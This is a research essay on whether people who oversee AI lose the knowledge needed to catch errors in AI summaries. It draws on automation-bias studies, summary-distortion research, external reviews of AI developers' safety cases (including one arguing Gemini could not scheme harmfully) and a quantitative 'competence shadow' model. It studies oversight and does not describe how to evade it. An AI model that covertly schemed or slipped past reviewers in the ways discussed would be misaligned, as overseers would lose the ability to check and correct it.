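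In a 2026 survey of US health-care workers cited by Scientific American, 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses worried about losing skills by relying on AI too much. Endoscopists who use AI seem less worried. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a survey of 124 of them at US veterans' hospitals, in which nearly 78 percent liked using AI and a quarter worried about overreliance.

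These figures don't measure how much skill clinicians have lost. They reflect worries about the future, and people are poor judges of their own learning, as the students who used chatbots showed. The accounting case suggests that people can also lose skill without worrying about it, since they may feel competent until the tool disappears. The three-quarters of endoscopists who reported no worry may have kept their skills, or they may have lost some without having had occasion to notice, and only an unaided test would show which.

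### Is reading a form of practice?

Pilots and endoscopists practise their skills by flying and performing endoscopies. But a reviewer reading a test report practises judgement only by questioning the method, so passive readers would lose little practice by switching to summaries.

After giving up source documents, even an expert who reads actively will probably lose up-to-date knowledge of the systems and tests under review before losing skill. Knowledge of how this year's agents fail goes out of date when next year's agents fail differently, even if the expert forgets nothing. The ability to tell whether a test supports a conclusion should last longer, particularly if the expert still uses it on other work.

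The reviewer in the invented case might therefore still think to ask how long the test tasks ran, but not about a kind of exclusion that testers adopted after the reviewer last read a full report. To an observer this would look like lost skill, although a few days of reading might fix it. Nobody seems to have measured the two losses separately in people who review AI.

The colonoscopy research shows how easily people who depend on condensed accounts can miss recent findings. Scientific American's article on skill loss, dated 18 June 2026, describes the Polish drop but doesn't mention the Norwegian trial result, published on 3 June. The editorial on the Japanese study describes the Polish drop as especially marked among less experienced doctors, although all 19 doctors in the Polish study were veterans. A reader of the Polish paper would have caught the editorial's error but not the article's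 omission, because the paper came out in 2025. Staying current takes wide reading as well as close reading, and summaries make wide reading much easier.

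## What it takes to catch an error in an AI summary

An informed reader can spot a false statement like the editorial's mistake about the Polish doctors, but some errors don't conflict with anything a reader knows. Suppose a safety team writes that its agent refused harmful requests in the runs it tested, and an AI summarises this as "the agent refuses harmful requests". Both sentences are believable, so even an expert has to compare the summary with the source to notice the distortion. An omission is even harder to notice, because every sentence in the summary can be true and faithful to the source, as in the invented case.

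Knowledge of the subject should therefore help more with some errors than with others. A reader who knows the subject can spot many false statements directly, but will catch a distortion that broadens a claim only if the claim sounds too good and the reader checks it. Nothing in the summary points to an omission, so only someone who already knows what a report should contain will notice it. How much overseers need knowledge they can't get from summaries depends partly on which of these errors AI summaries make.

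### Findings that grow in the summary

The largest count of distortions is in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries by 10 models of abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals, and checked whether the summaries drew broader conclusions than the originals. They looked for three changes: a finding about some patients becoming a statement about patients in general, the past tense becoming the present, or a description becoming a recommendation. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives the example of a treatment that "was effective in this study" but "is effective" in the summary.

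Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion of this sort, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. The number of summaries with one rose to 80 when the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies. Summaries from six of the 10 models had broad conclusions significantly more often than the original abstracts did, while those from GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of Claude did not. Compared with summaries that experts had written for doctors, the AI summaries overall had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion.

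The study's highest figure, 73 percent, is the result for one model, LLaMA 3.3 70B, with its worst prompt, though people often quote it as the share of AI summaries that are wrong. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't judge whether the broader conclusions were false, and a treatment that was effective in a good trial may well be effective more generally. In a safety report, though, a release decision can depend on whether a finding covers only the runs the testers did.

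### What more recent models get wrong

Developers have since replaced all 10 of those models, and newer studies can't show whether distortion has become rarer because they measure different things. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on material that included news, science and European law. Three people rated each summary without knowing who had written it. They ranked the human summary above the model's 66 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the model.

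On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. This combination is awkward for an overseer, because readers have less reason to stop and check a text that flows well. These are average ratings, so they don't show how many summaries contained a serious error.

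In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator checked AI summaries of clinical trials, scoring 51 pairs of outputs from three models on a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The models did fairly well on statistics (2.73) and on reporting results without a favourable slant (2.71). They did badly on unsupported claims (1.55), because all three regularly added statements that the annotator couldn't trace to the trial record.

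A claim that the source doesn't support may still be true. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues point out that checks against the source alone also penalise correct background knowledge, which human writers often add on purpose. But some additions are plainly wrong. *Averaging Bias* (2026) describes a summary that credited a company called Saffron Edge with providing cloud services and cited a passage in the source. The source was about Miami-Dade's in-house cloud and never mentioned the company. Most readers, including experts on cloud computing, would have no reason to doubt the sentence until they looked up the passage.

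*I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (CJR, 2025) describes a journalist's test of four chatbots, which summarised minutes and transcripts of local government meetings in about 200 and about 500 words. Omissions were a bigger problem than invented facts. The short summaries contained almost no invented facts, and those from three of the four chatbots beat the human-written ones. The long summaries contained only about half of the facts in the human versions. ChatGPT-4o invented or misstated fewer than 1 percent of its facts.

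These models are also more than a year old, and the human writers set a high standard by spending three to four hours on each summary. A missing fact may be trivial. Still, if the pattern holds for safety reports, false statements will be rarer than omissions, so an overseer who can spot false statements will be good at catching the less common problem. There is no known count of how often current models omit a limitation that would change a reviewer's decision.

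### Summaries of summaries

A summary may itself condense other summaries. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied the effect of repeated summarising with a version of the telephone game. They gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news story about a plan to renovate libraries and told it to pass on the important parts to another AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received only that message and did the same, and so on for 100 steps. They ran the chain 100 times and tracked 26 details from the story.

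On average, 8.8 details (34 percent) survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived. Hedges, such as a councilman's remark that the budget was "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step. At that rate, two or three steps are enough to lose most of the hedging, so the result matters even though nobody is likely to read a summary that has been passed on 100 times. The instruction to pass on only the "important parts" probably increased the loss, and the experiment used only one model.

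The chains sometimes also made claims sound less certain. In another experiment, the researchers started with 10 texts about artificial sweeteners that ranged from very tentative to absurdly confident. After 100 steps, all 10 had drifted to about the same moderate level of confidence, so a reader could no longer tell how confident each one had originally been.

Ghafouri and Ferrara then tested human readers with four factual questions. People who read the original library story answered 81 percent correctly, and people who read the version from the end of the chain answered 42 percent. The second group scored 78, 88, 2 and 1 percent on the separate questions, which is consistent with its reported average of 1.69 out of 4. The first group's average is 3.24 in the paper's text, which fits the 81 percent, but 3.49 in its table, which would be 87 percent. The 3.49 probably ended up in the wrong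 row, because it is also the average for a different question, about whether the story contained enough information.

Scores dropped because the text had lost information, not because readers had forgotten it. Only 1 percent could name the councilman who had voted against the plan, because he was almost always missing from the relayed story. Readers rated the relayed story as less sufficient than the original (2.86 versus 3.49 on a seven-point scale), so a large omission can be somewhat noticeable. But at about 50 words, the story may just have looked too short. Readers found the relayed versions of the sweetener texts more credible than the originals.

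### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Knowledge clearly helps some people resist bad advice, and the best evidence comes from medical images. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale for breast imaging and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

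| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a test with only correct suggestions would have shown almost no benefit from experience. Experience did reduce automation bias. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got most of those mammograms wrong.

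The experiment compared good suggestions with bad ones but had no condition without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did include this baseline, and wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below it.

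A smaller experiment found that the most experienced readers weren't affected. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI markings. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers' "unremarkable" ratings fell from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readers in each group, one or two experts who were unusually resistant to the AI's markings could explain why this result differs from the mammography result.

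Sánchez cautions that the mammography figures don't carry over directly to practice, partly because the suggestions were wrong in 30 percent of the main set. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3 percent. It isn't obvious whether the higher error rate makes the mammography figures overstate or understate the harm in practice. Trusting the AI could mislead the mammography radiologists more often, but they also had more chances to become suspicious of it. Someone who sees one bad summary in 50 may have stopped checking for errors before it appears.

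Neither experiment with scans isolated the effect of knowledge, because very experienced readers are also older, more senior and perhaps more willing to disagree with a machine. Shen and Tamkin's debugging result is still the nearest thing to a test of whether people who learn less catch fewer errors. In that study, developers who had learned a library with AI were weakest at finding faults in code.

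### Doctors checking what a language model wrote

Reviewing an AI-drafted message is more like checking a summary than reading a scan is. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained an inaccuracy or a potentially harmful omission. Only about 25 to 35 percent of the physicians dealt properly with each error. They sent 35 to 45 percent of the flawed drafts unedited, yet 75 percent of the physicians considered the drafts safe. According to Medical Economics, all but one physician sent at least one reply that contained an error.

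Primary care physicians answer messages like these as part of their job, so a lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to explain most of the misses. They probably read the drafts as something to approve, whereas writing the replies themselves would have forced them to think about what each patient needed to hear.

Teaching people about AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately added errors to the recommendations for three of the cases.

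The physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only three of the six cases in the flawed set contained errors. If those errors didn't lower scores on the other three cases, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but it wasn't enough to prevent the drop in scores.

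In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded doctors' answers before they saw the AI's, which makes it possible to separate what the doctors knew from their deference to the AI. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw an AI's answer with passages from the sources it cited, and could change their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

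The published counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 48 of these, the doctors had already picked the right answer, and they kept it in 31. In the other 44, they had started with a wrong answer and never ended up with the right one. This is partly to be expected, since those questions may have been harder and nothing on the screen pointed to the right answer. But the result strongly supports the claim that people need knowledge to catch an AI's errors.

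In these cases, 17 doctors' decisions went from right to wrong. Those doctors had the relevant knowledge and had just used it, but they still deferred to the model. An overseer reading a summary is in a weaker position, because they usually haven't settled on an answer before they see the model's.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Measuring how well someone catches errors takes two numbers. The hit rate is the share of flawed summaries that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound summaries that they flag. The hit rate means little alone, since a reviewer who flags everything will catch every error without separating flawed summaries from sound ones. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) describes physicians who made both kinds of error, trusting some incorrect AI outputs and distrusting some correct ones.

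Suppose a reviewer reads 200 summaries in a year, 10 of them seriously flawed. The reviewer's hit rate falls from 80 to 50 percent, while their false-alarm rate stays at 10 percent.

| | Hit rate 80% | Hit rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed summaries caught | 8 | 5 |
| Flawed summaries missed | 2 | 5 |
| Sound summaries flagged by mistake | 19 | 19 |
| Total flagged | 27 | 24 |
| Judgements that were correct | 89.5% | 88.0% |

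The number of serious errors that get through rises from two to five. A manager would have trouble noticing, because the reviewer still flags about two summaries a month and still judges almost nine in ten correctly. Flawed summaries are rare, so overall accuracy mostly measures how the reviewer handles sound ones. To see that the reviewer is catching fewer errors, the manager would have to know which summaries were flawed, for example by planting some.

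False alarms can also help to distinguish lost knowledge from automation bias. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such judgements, separates a person's ability to distinguish flawed and sound summaries from how suspicious they must be before they flag one. It measures the ability as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For the reviewer with an 80 percent hit rate and a 10 percent false-alarm rate, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. If the hit rate falls to 50 percent and the false-alarm rate stays the same, d′ falls to 0 − (−1.28), or about 1.3, which means the reviewer has become less able to distinguish the two kinds of summary.

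Suppose the reviewer's ability had stayed at 2.1 and they had only become more trusting, until they caught half of the flawed summaries. Their false-alarm rate would also have dropped, to about 1.7 percent, so they would have wrongly flagged 3 sound summaries instead of 19. They would miss five serious errors, as the reviewer whose ability fell does, but they would need a reason to doubt the tool rather than more training.

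In practice the two causes will overlap. Someone who trusts a tool tends to read its output less carefully, which also makes them worse at telling flawed summaries from sound ones. A steady false-alarm rate therefore suggests, but does not prove, that a reviewer has lost knowledge.

### Opening the source, or asking a second AI

To catch distortions, reviewers largely don't need to remember anything they can look up. Anyone who reads the two versions side by side can see that "in the runs we tried" is missing, which an expert working from memory can't do. A careful novice with the source open should also beat an expert without it on errors like the Saffron Edge sentence.

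It is hard to get people to open the source and then read it sceptically. Only about one in four of Melumad and Yun's participants opened any of the links in an AI answer. Chanda and colleagues removed the need to open links. They showed doctors the cited passages on screen, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and asked them to judge whether each passage supported the AI's answer.

When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors who thought none of the cited passages supported the AI kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one passage supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. No passage could have established a wrong answer, so these doctors had mistaken text on the right topic for evidence. Apparent support also made doctors more likely to accept correct advice. They adopted it 77 percent of the time when they saw support and 34 percent when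 they didn't. A citation seems to have raised their trust in the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

These groups are very small. The researchers also didn't control which passages seemed supportive, so the misleading ones may have come with harder questions. And an overseer with the full source, rather than a highlighted extract, might come across the sentence that undermines the claim. But finding that sentence in a 200-page report takes effort, and research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* found that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

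Knowledge also affects how people use a source. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes how specialists tested an AI system that answered questions about scientific papers. They asked questions designed to expose particular weaknesses, paid close attention to numbers, tables and figures, and checked the paper to see whether the system had used the right section. A novice with the same paper wouldn't know which number to check first.

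A second AI can check a summary against a long source without getting tired. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a small detector that compares an answer with its source. On a general benchmark, it ranked a faulty answer as more suspicious than a sound one 97.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For scientific claims, the figure was 80.8 percent, even after the researchers adapted the method to biomedical text. A detector like this checks whether the source supports what the summary contains, so it would pass a faithful summary that left out the one-hour cutoff.

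Larger models can look for omissions too. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues had the five models judge summaries, and excluded each model's verdicts on its own. The models agreed with the human raters that the human-written summaries were more informative. This suggests that they can recognise, at least on average, when another model's summary contains too little. AI critics, a proposed method of scalable oversight, build on the same ability.

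Some evidence suggests that people add little to a good AI. The doctors in the dermatology study did no better with the AI's help than the AI did alone, and *AI Consilium* (2026) cites two randomised trials in which doctors working with a language model didn't clearly beat the model. An essay in JAMA, as described by Medical Economics, argues that where AI consistently outperforms people, it also outperforms people and AI together. If that applied to checking summaries, an overseer's loss of knowledge would matter much less. But those studies scored diagnoses and treatment decisions against standards that experts had already settled, and a reviewer deciding whether tests are good enough for a release has no such standard.

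In the invented case, a second model given the full report and told to list every exclusion missing from the summary would probably find the cutoff, because the testers had disclosed it. If they had never thought to try long tasks, or had left the exclusion out of the report, neither a person nor a model could find the problem by comparing the summary with the report. A model might still suggest testing long tasks, along with many other things, and the reviewer would have to know enough to pick that one out.

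## AI in safety documentation, and a model of its effect on reviewers

Engineers have started using AI to draft safety documents, search them and look for weak points in them, mostly in fields such as nuclear power and aviation, where approval depends on long written arguments. Even a reviewer who reads the source document may therefore be reading text that a language model helped write. These uses give some indication of whether AI is taking over the reading that overseers used to do.

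### A nuclear safety chapter written by a model

In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) describe a trial at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government centre for nuclear research. They had a Microsoft tool built on GPT-4o write one chapter of the safety analysis for a hypothetical reactor inside a facility that will test small reactors. The tool searched a library of design documents and engineering calculations and combined relevant passages into a description of the plant and an overview of its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

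Nuclear safety analysts who read the chapter estimated that a draft like this would save about half the time it takes to write a safety analysis by hand, though nobody measured the saving. They also found errors that an expert can catch on sight. The chapter included features that belong to other kinds of reactor, such as control with boric acid, and a power output of 600 megawatts in a facility built for reactors of up to 20 megawatts.

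A different error would be harder to spot. The tool gave the containment building's maximum leak rate as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the limit in the design document was 5,500, and most readers would need that document open to notice. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got the limit right when given the same prompt, but GPT-5.2 left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. Claude's version got full marks on every measure, so better models may remove much of this problem.

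The chapter is an AI summary of the design documents, so a government reviewer could read every page of it without seeing the records behind it. The laboratory also hopes to give Department of Energy reviewers an AI interface for querying the project's data directly. Reviewers would then be using AI search in their own work, although it might also bring them closer to the original records than a finished document does.

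Another advantage, according to Sinha Roy and colleagues, is that the people who ran the tool weren't nuclear safety specialists. This frees scarce experts for other work. But writing first drafts is presumably one way people become specialists, and the trial didn't assess what anyone learned.

### AI that looks for holes in an argument

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) surveyed research on using language models for assurance cases, a category of arguments that includes safety cases. They found 14 works, eight of which evaluated the idea. Some researchers quizzed a model about the notation for these arguments, which it could have learned from online manuals. Others tested whether a model could reproduce an argument people had already written, or compared how well several models did this.

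In one test, a model looked for "defeaters", or reasons for doubt, for 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. It completely matched more than half of the defeaters people had listed. The examples in such tests were small academic ones, and Graydon and Lehman point out that they came from papers older than the models' training data, so the models may have seen the answers. Graydon and Lehman conclude that the studies hadn't shown that the models were effective.

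They also describe a Google search for safety cases for "PES", which in this field means programmable electronic systems. The AI Overview treated the term as personal protective equipment and discussed masks and gloves. An engineer would easily notice the mistake, but a newcomer might not.

The survey dates from May 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then, but its main concern is with the people supervising them, which better models don't resolve. Graydon and Lehman note that supervising a model's argument is a different task from writing one, and that nobody knows how well people do it. They worry that automation makes the necessary thinking both harder to do and more tempting to skip, and they call for experiments on how people perform.

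*People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (Bloomfield, 2025) distinguishes two reasons why assurance cases are hard work. One is that they involve large, complicated documents, and automating the handling of these is a gain. The other is that people have to work to understand the system, which is a large part of what the case is for. A tool that removes this work could produce a good document but leave its owners knowing less about the system.

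Bloomfield's own experiments illustrate how easily the two get mixed up. Gemini Pro translated 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple logical form and then back into English, and changed or lost the meaning of 36, about 13 percent. One claim lost the words "necessary to support safe operations". In a second exercise, Bloomfield had ChatGPT and Gemini look for defeaters in a project report. The models found many sensible ones, including the general class of the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, but not the defeater itself. Only someone who already had it in mind could have noticed that it was missing. In this one expert's informal judgement, the exchange was useful for understanding but also "somewhat addictive", and it can displace actual thinking.

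None of this research measured what the human reviewers learned. The Idaho team estimated time saved and rated the drafts, and the studies in the NASA survey tested models. Bloomfield wants future evaluations to measure understanding separately from efficiency.

### What close readers of AI safety documents found

People who oversee the most capable AI systems have to read system cards, safety cases and risk reports, in which a developer gives its view of the catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and its August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

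The wording of these documents needs care. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment, meaning AI behaviour or goals that conflict with what its developers intend, takes up more than 60 pages and makes eight numbered claims. One is that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour without anyone knowing is "very unlikely". The four claims beneath it are each worded more weakly, as either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, four weaker claims can justify a stronger one, but not if they share a flaw. A reader can't judge whether they do from a summary that gives only "very unlikely".

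Close reading of this kind takes a lot of work. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026), six reviewers spent about four person-months on a single safety case. In that safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one.

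One premise was that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind described its evidence for this as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph drawing an analogy with human employees. A summary would very likely have repeated DeepMind's description, and its readers would have assumed that the evidence was more substantial.

The reviewers also offered two counterexamples to the premise. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a botched software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. The Knight Capital case doesn't quite meet the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which was losses above $1 billion or large numbers of deaths or injuries. The CrowdStrike case does work as a counterexample, because although the crash was an accident,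 someone with the same access could presumably have caused it on purpose without much stealth.

Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. The invented report had a similar gap, since its runs stopped at an hour while the jobs last all night. However, the reviewers held the safety case to the standard of a real deployment decision, and it's unclear whether DeepMind ever used it for one.

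The team found all this from public documents, with little help from DeepMind, so close reading can evidently reveal a lot. It's less clear how much specialist knowledge such reading takes. Everyone on the team had a strong technical background, but some had never worked on a safety case.

Sometimes even close reading isn't enough. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. Its reviewers didn't think Anthropic's February report adequately supported the conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). For the August report, Anthropic gave METR a private version and a lot of unpublished data. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold that applied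 to them (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Anthropic was also less certain in the private version than in the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, quotes the public report as saying that Anthropic's research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

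On this point the public report was itself a summary that had left out a hedge, so someone who studied all 186 pages would have come away with the same impression as someone who read an accurate half-page summary. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, so its readers face a similar limit. Expertise still helps, since an experienced reader might ask how wide the uncertainty around "not yet" was, but reading more of the published text wouldn't have answered that question.

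METR's access also varies. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the text of the internal report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight.

An AI with access to the records can do some of this reviewing too. Anthropic let a copy of its Mythos 5 model search internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft August report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The model wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them.

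This is some of the best evidence that AI can cover material that overseers have no time to read. A team with four person-months could not have searched a whole company's records. But the review came from a Claude model and covered a developer's assessment of Claude models, as noted in its opening. Only someone who knew the records independently could tell whether the review had missed anything.

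The same report describes AI deciding what people read. Anthropic discovered that for 11 months its filters against biological weapons had not run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors. The Next Web reports that the company had Claude Sonnet 5 screen the contractors' side of all of them. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, most of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Nobody could have read 133 million exchanges, so AI didn't replace reading that people would otherwise have done. But staff read only flagged transcripts, and estimating how often the model missed something would require a sample of the ones it didn't flag.

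### The competence shadow

In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) tries to quantify what happens when a person reviews an AI-written safety analysis. Siddique, who also worked on the DeepMind review, uses the title phrase for the way an AI's analysis narrows what its reader thinks to look for. The model describes engineers listing hazards, but an overseer who reads an AI summary before forming a view is in much the same position.

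Siddique models a system with a fixed set of safety problems. The AI finds a share A of them, and a person working alone would find a share H. Siddique sets A at 0.65 and H at 0.85. If the person kept their full ability while reviewing the AI's work, they would find 85 percent of what it missed, and the two together would find 94.8 percent of the problems. Four effects then reduce the reviewer's contribution, each removing a fraction of what the previous ones left.

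| Effect | What it means | Share of ability kept | Problems found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | The AI's categories make other kinds of problem harder to think of | 0.8 | 88.8% |
| Attention allocation | Most effort goes into checking the AI's findings, leaving less for a fresh search | 0.3 | 72.1% |
| Confidence asymmetry | Reviewers drop some of their own findings because the AI didn't have them | 0.7 | 70.0% |
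| Time compression | Managers see how fast the AI is and shorten the schedule | 0.6 | 68.0% |

The reviewer keeps a share s of their ability, where s = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.10. For k reviewers, the expected share of problems found is

Q = A + (1 − A) × [1 − (1 − s × H)^k]

With one reviewer, the chance of finding any given problem that the AI missed is 0.10 × 0.85, or about 0.09. The AI missed 35 percent of the problems, so the reviewer adds about three percentage points (0.35 × 0.09) to the AI's 65. Together they find 68 percent, 17 points less than the reviewer would have found without AI.

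Siddique chose these illustrative values to fit research on automation bias and states that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The 68 percent figure is therefore an example of how the effects could combine, not an estimate of how badly real reviewers do.

Attention allocation causes by far the largest drop, but its value is among the easiest to doubt. The model assumes that someone who spends 30 percent of their effort on a fresh search finds 30 percent as much as they would with full effort. People usually find the obvious problems first, so they should find more than that with the first 30 percent of their effort. The formula is more robust when used to calculate how strong the shadow must be before AI does harm. If the AI finds 65 percent of the problems, the reviewer must keep about 67 percent of their ability for the pair to do as well as the reviewer would alone. An experiment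 could test whether real reviewers keep that much.

Siddique also calculates the share of problems the AI would have to find for this arrangement to do no harm, and gives it as 0.74. This appears to be an error, because the formula gives 0.84. An AI that found 74 percent of the problems would bring the total found to only 76 percent.

### Comparing like with like

Siddique compares reviewing after the AI with other arrangements. In one, people and the AI each analyse the system without seeing the other's work, and someone then combines the results. With three people, this finds 88 percent of the problems. Reviewing after the AI finds 68 percent with one reviewer, but the formula gives about 73 percent with three, so the difference for the same number of people is about 15 points, not 20.

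With one person instead of three, the separate analyses find about 84 percent, slightly less than the 85 percent the person finds alone. This happens because the formula for separate analyses deducts 12 points for blind spots that everyone shares, and the other formulas don't. Three reviewers who had all read the same AI analysis would surely share blind spots too, so 73 percent is probably too high for them. With Siddique's values, working separately still finds more after these corrections.

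In another arrangement, the person analyses the system first and then asks the AI what they missed. Siddique assumes that seeing the person's analysis makes the AI 30 percent less likely to find something new, and that the person accepts 70 percent of what it does find:

Q = H + (1 − H) × 0.7 × 0.7 × A

This comes to 89.8 percent, the best result. However, the formula leaves out time compression, even though Siddique's definition applies it to the person's first analysis. If managers cut the time by 40 percent, as they do in the 68 percent case, the result falls to about 67 percent and the advantage disappears. Under the milder time pressure that Siddique suggests for separate analyses, the result is 81 percent. In this model, then, working first helps only if the person gets enough time.

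### When the reviewers lose skill

Siddique treats everyone's ability as fixed. The formulas can show what would happen if years of relying on AI reduced H, the share of problems a person can find alone, from 0.85 to 0.50. The table uses Siddique's other values, with one person in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Problems found, H = 0.85 | Problems found, H = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 85.0% | 50.0% |
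| Person and AI work separately | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Person first, then AI | 89.8% | 65.9% |
| AI first, then person reviews | 68.0% | 66.8% |

Losing expertise does the most harm when the process relies on it. Losing this much skill lowers the result by 24 points when people analyse first, but by about one point when they review after the AI, because the reviewer was adding only three points to begin with. Even a reviewer who would find every problem when working alone would bring the total to just 68.5 percent when reviewing after the AI.

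An organisation that has people review after the AI could therefore see almost no change in its results even as its experts lost much of their skill. It would discover the loss when it tried having people do their analysis before the AI. With skilled people, that switch raises the share of problems found from 68 to almost 90 percent. Once they have lost the skill, the switch does not help, and by these formulas it slightly lowers the share.

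The same numbers can also be used to argue the opposite. If a process makes little use of people's expertise, losing that expertise does little harm, and the organisation would gain more from buying a better AI. Raising the AI's share from 0.65 to 0.85 lifts the result of reviewing after it to 86 percent, which is higher than any amount of training could achieve. Anyone who expects AI to improve that much could reasonably decide that reviewers' skills aren't worth maintaining, at least for problems the AI can find.

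But the near-zero effect of lost skill comes directly from the assumption that reviewers keep only a tenth of their ability. If they kept two-thirds, the same loss of skill would cause a drop of about eight points. With 40 percent less time, it would still cause a 14-point drop where people analyse first, so the direction of the comparison doesn't depend on giving them unlimited time.

The model also counts only problems that nobody found. It assumes that the AI's findings are all correct and that the reviewer keeps every one. In the Idaho trial, the analysts contributed largely by recognising statements that didn't belong, such as boric acid control in a reactor that doesn't use it. A reviewer who had lost that knowledge would let those statements through, and the formula wouldn't count these errors. Expertise is probably worth more in a review of AI output than the table suggests, though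 nobody has measured how much more.

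## Where scalable oversight depends on expert people

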